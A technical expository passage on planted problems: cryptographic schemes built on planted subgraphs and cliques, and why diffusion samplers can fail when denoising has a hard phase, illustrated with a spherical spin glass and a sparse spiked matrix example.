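Applebaum, Barak and Wigderson also proposed a scheme that plants a small set of vertices with unusually few neighbours in a sparse bipartite graph. The scheme's security also depends on a generator of random-looking bits, each computed from a few input bits. In 2023, Andrej Bogdanov, Pravesh Kothari and Alon Rosen combined features of the two schemes and used low-degree polynomials to argue that the combined scheme is secure. Mao's counterexample weakens arguments of that type, although it does not break the scheme. Designers also have to avoid bad parameters and instances.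 In 2026, Błasiok, Lou, Rosen and Sudan found easy instances of noisy k-XOR.

Planted cliques offer less security, because exhaustive search finds them in time n^(O(log n)), but they can still make some protocols more efficient. In 2023, Damiano Abram, Amos Beimel and colleagues used variants of the planted clique conjecture to design secret-sharing schemes for certain groups of users, with shares of only about log n bits. They also designed a protocol that lets two people reveal a function of their inputs, and nothing else, to a third person. Its messages are shorter than is possible for a protocol secure against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

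### Samplers that have to denoise

Diffusion models, which generate most AI images, start from pure noise and remove it gradually. In the mathematical version, the sampler simulates a signal that emerges from noise,

Y_t = t x* + √t w,

where w is standard Gaussian noise and x* is a draw from the target distribution. The sampler does not have x*. At each moment it moves Y in the direction of the posterior mean of x* given the current Y, and adds fresh noise. If it computes every posterior mean correctly, Y_t/t converges to a genuine sample. It therefore has to solve a planted problem at every signal strength t, from zero upwards. An autoregressive model, which generates one variable at a time, meets a related problem. It has to compute the marginal of the next variable given the ones it has already drawn, so its data are a growing part of x*.

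Davide Ghio, Yatin Dandi, Krzakala and Zdeborová studied in 2023 what happens when one of these planted problems has a hard phase. The three-way spin glass on the sphere, with energies of variance N/2 as in Derrida's model, shows the effect. At temperature T, the overlap m between the posterior mean and x* satisfies

m/(1−m) = t + 3m²/(2T²).

The first term on the right is the information from Y_t, and the second is the information that the spins provide about each other. At T = 0.64, this equation has two stable solutions for t between about 0.077 and 0.105. From t ≈ 0.092, the correct solution is the one with the larger overlap, about 0.52. A message passing denoiser that starts at t = 0 and follows the signal as it grows stays on the other solution, with an overlap of at most 0.23, until t reaches 0.105. Between t ≈ 0.092 and 0.105, it therefore gives the sampler the wrong direction.

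This hard phase exists at temperatures just below 0.667. Langevin dynamics samples the same glass quickly down to T ≈ 0.612, where the glassy states appear, so it succeeds between the two temperatures, where the diffusion sampler fails. Ghio and colleagues also found distributions for which the reverse is true.

Andrea Montanari and Viet Vu gave a more extreme example in 2025. They draw a vector with a small fraction of nonzero entries and multiply it by its own transpose. The resulting matrix is trivial to sample because a program can pick the nonzero positions at random. But removing noise from it is the sparse spiked matrix problem, which has a hard phase. If the usual conjecture about that problem is true, no polynomial-time denoiser computes the posterior mean accurately enough at all noise levels.

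Training may not reveal the failure. Montanari and Vu proved that any polynomial-time denoiser can be changed so that the sampler produces the wrong distribution while the denoiser's average error, which training minimises, hardly increases. A diffusion model could avoid the difficulty in their example by generating the vector first and multiplying afterwards, because the vector's entries are nearly independent and easy to denoise.
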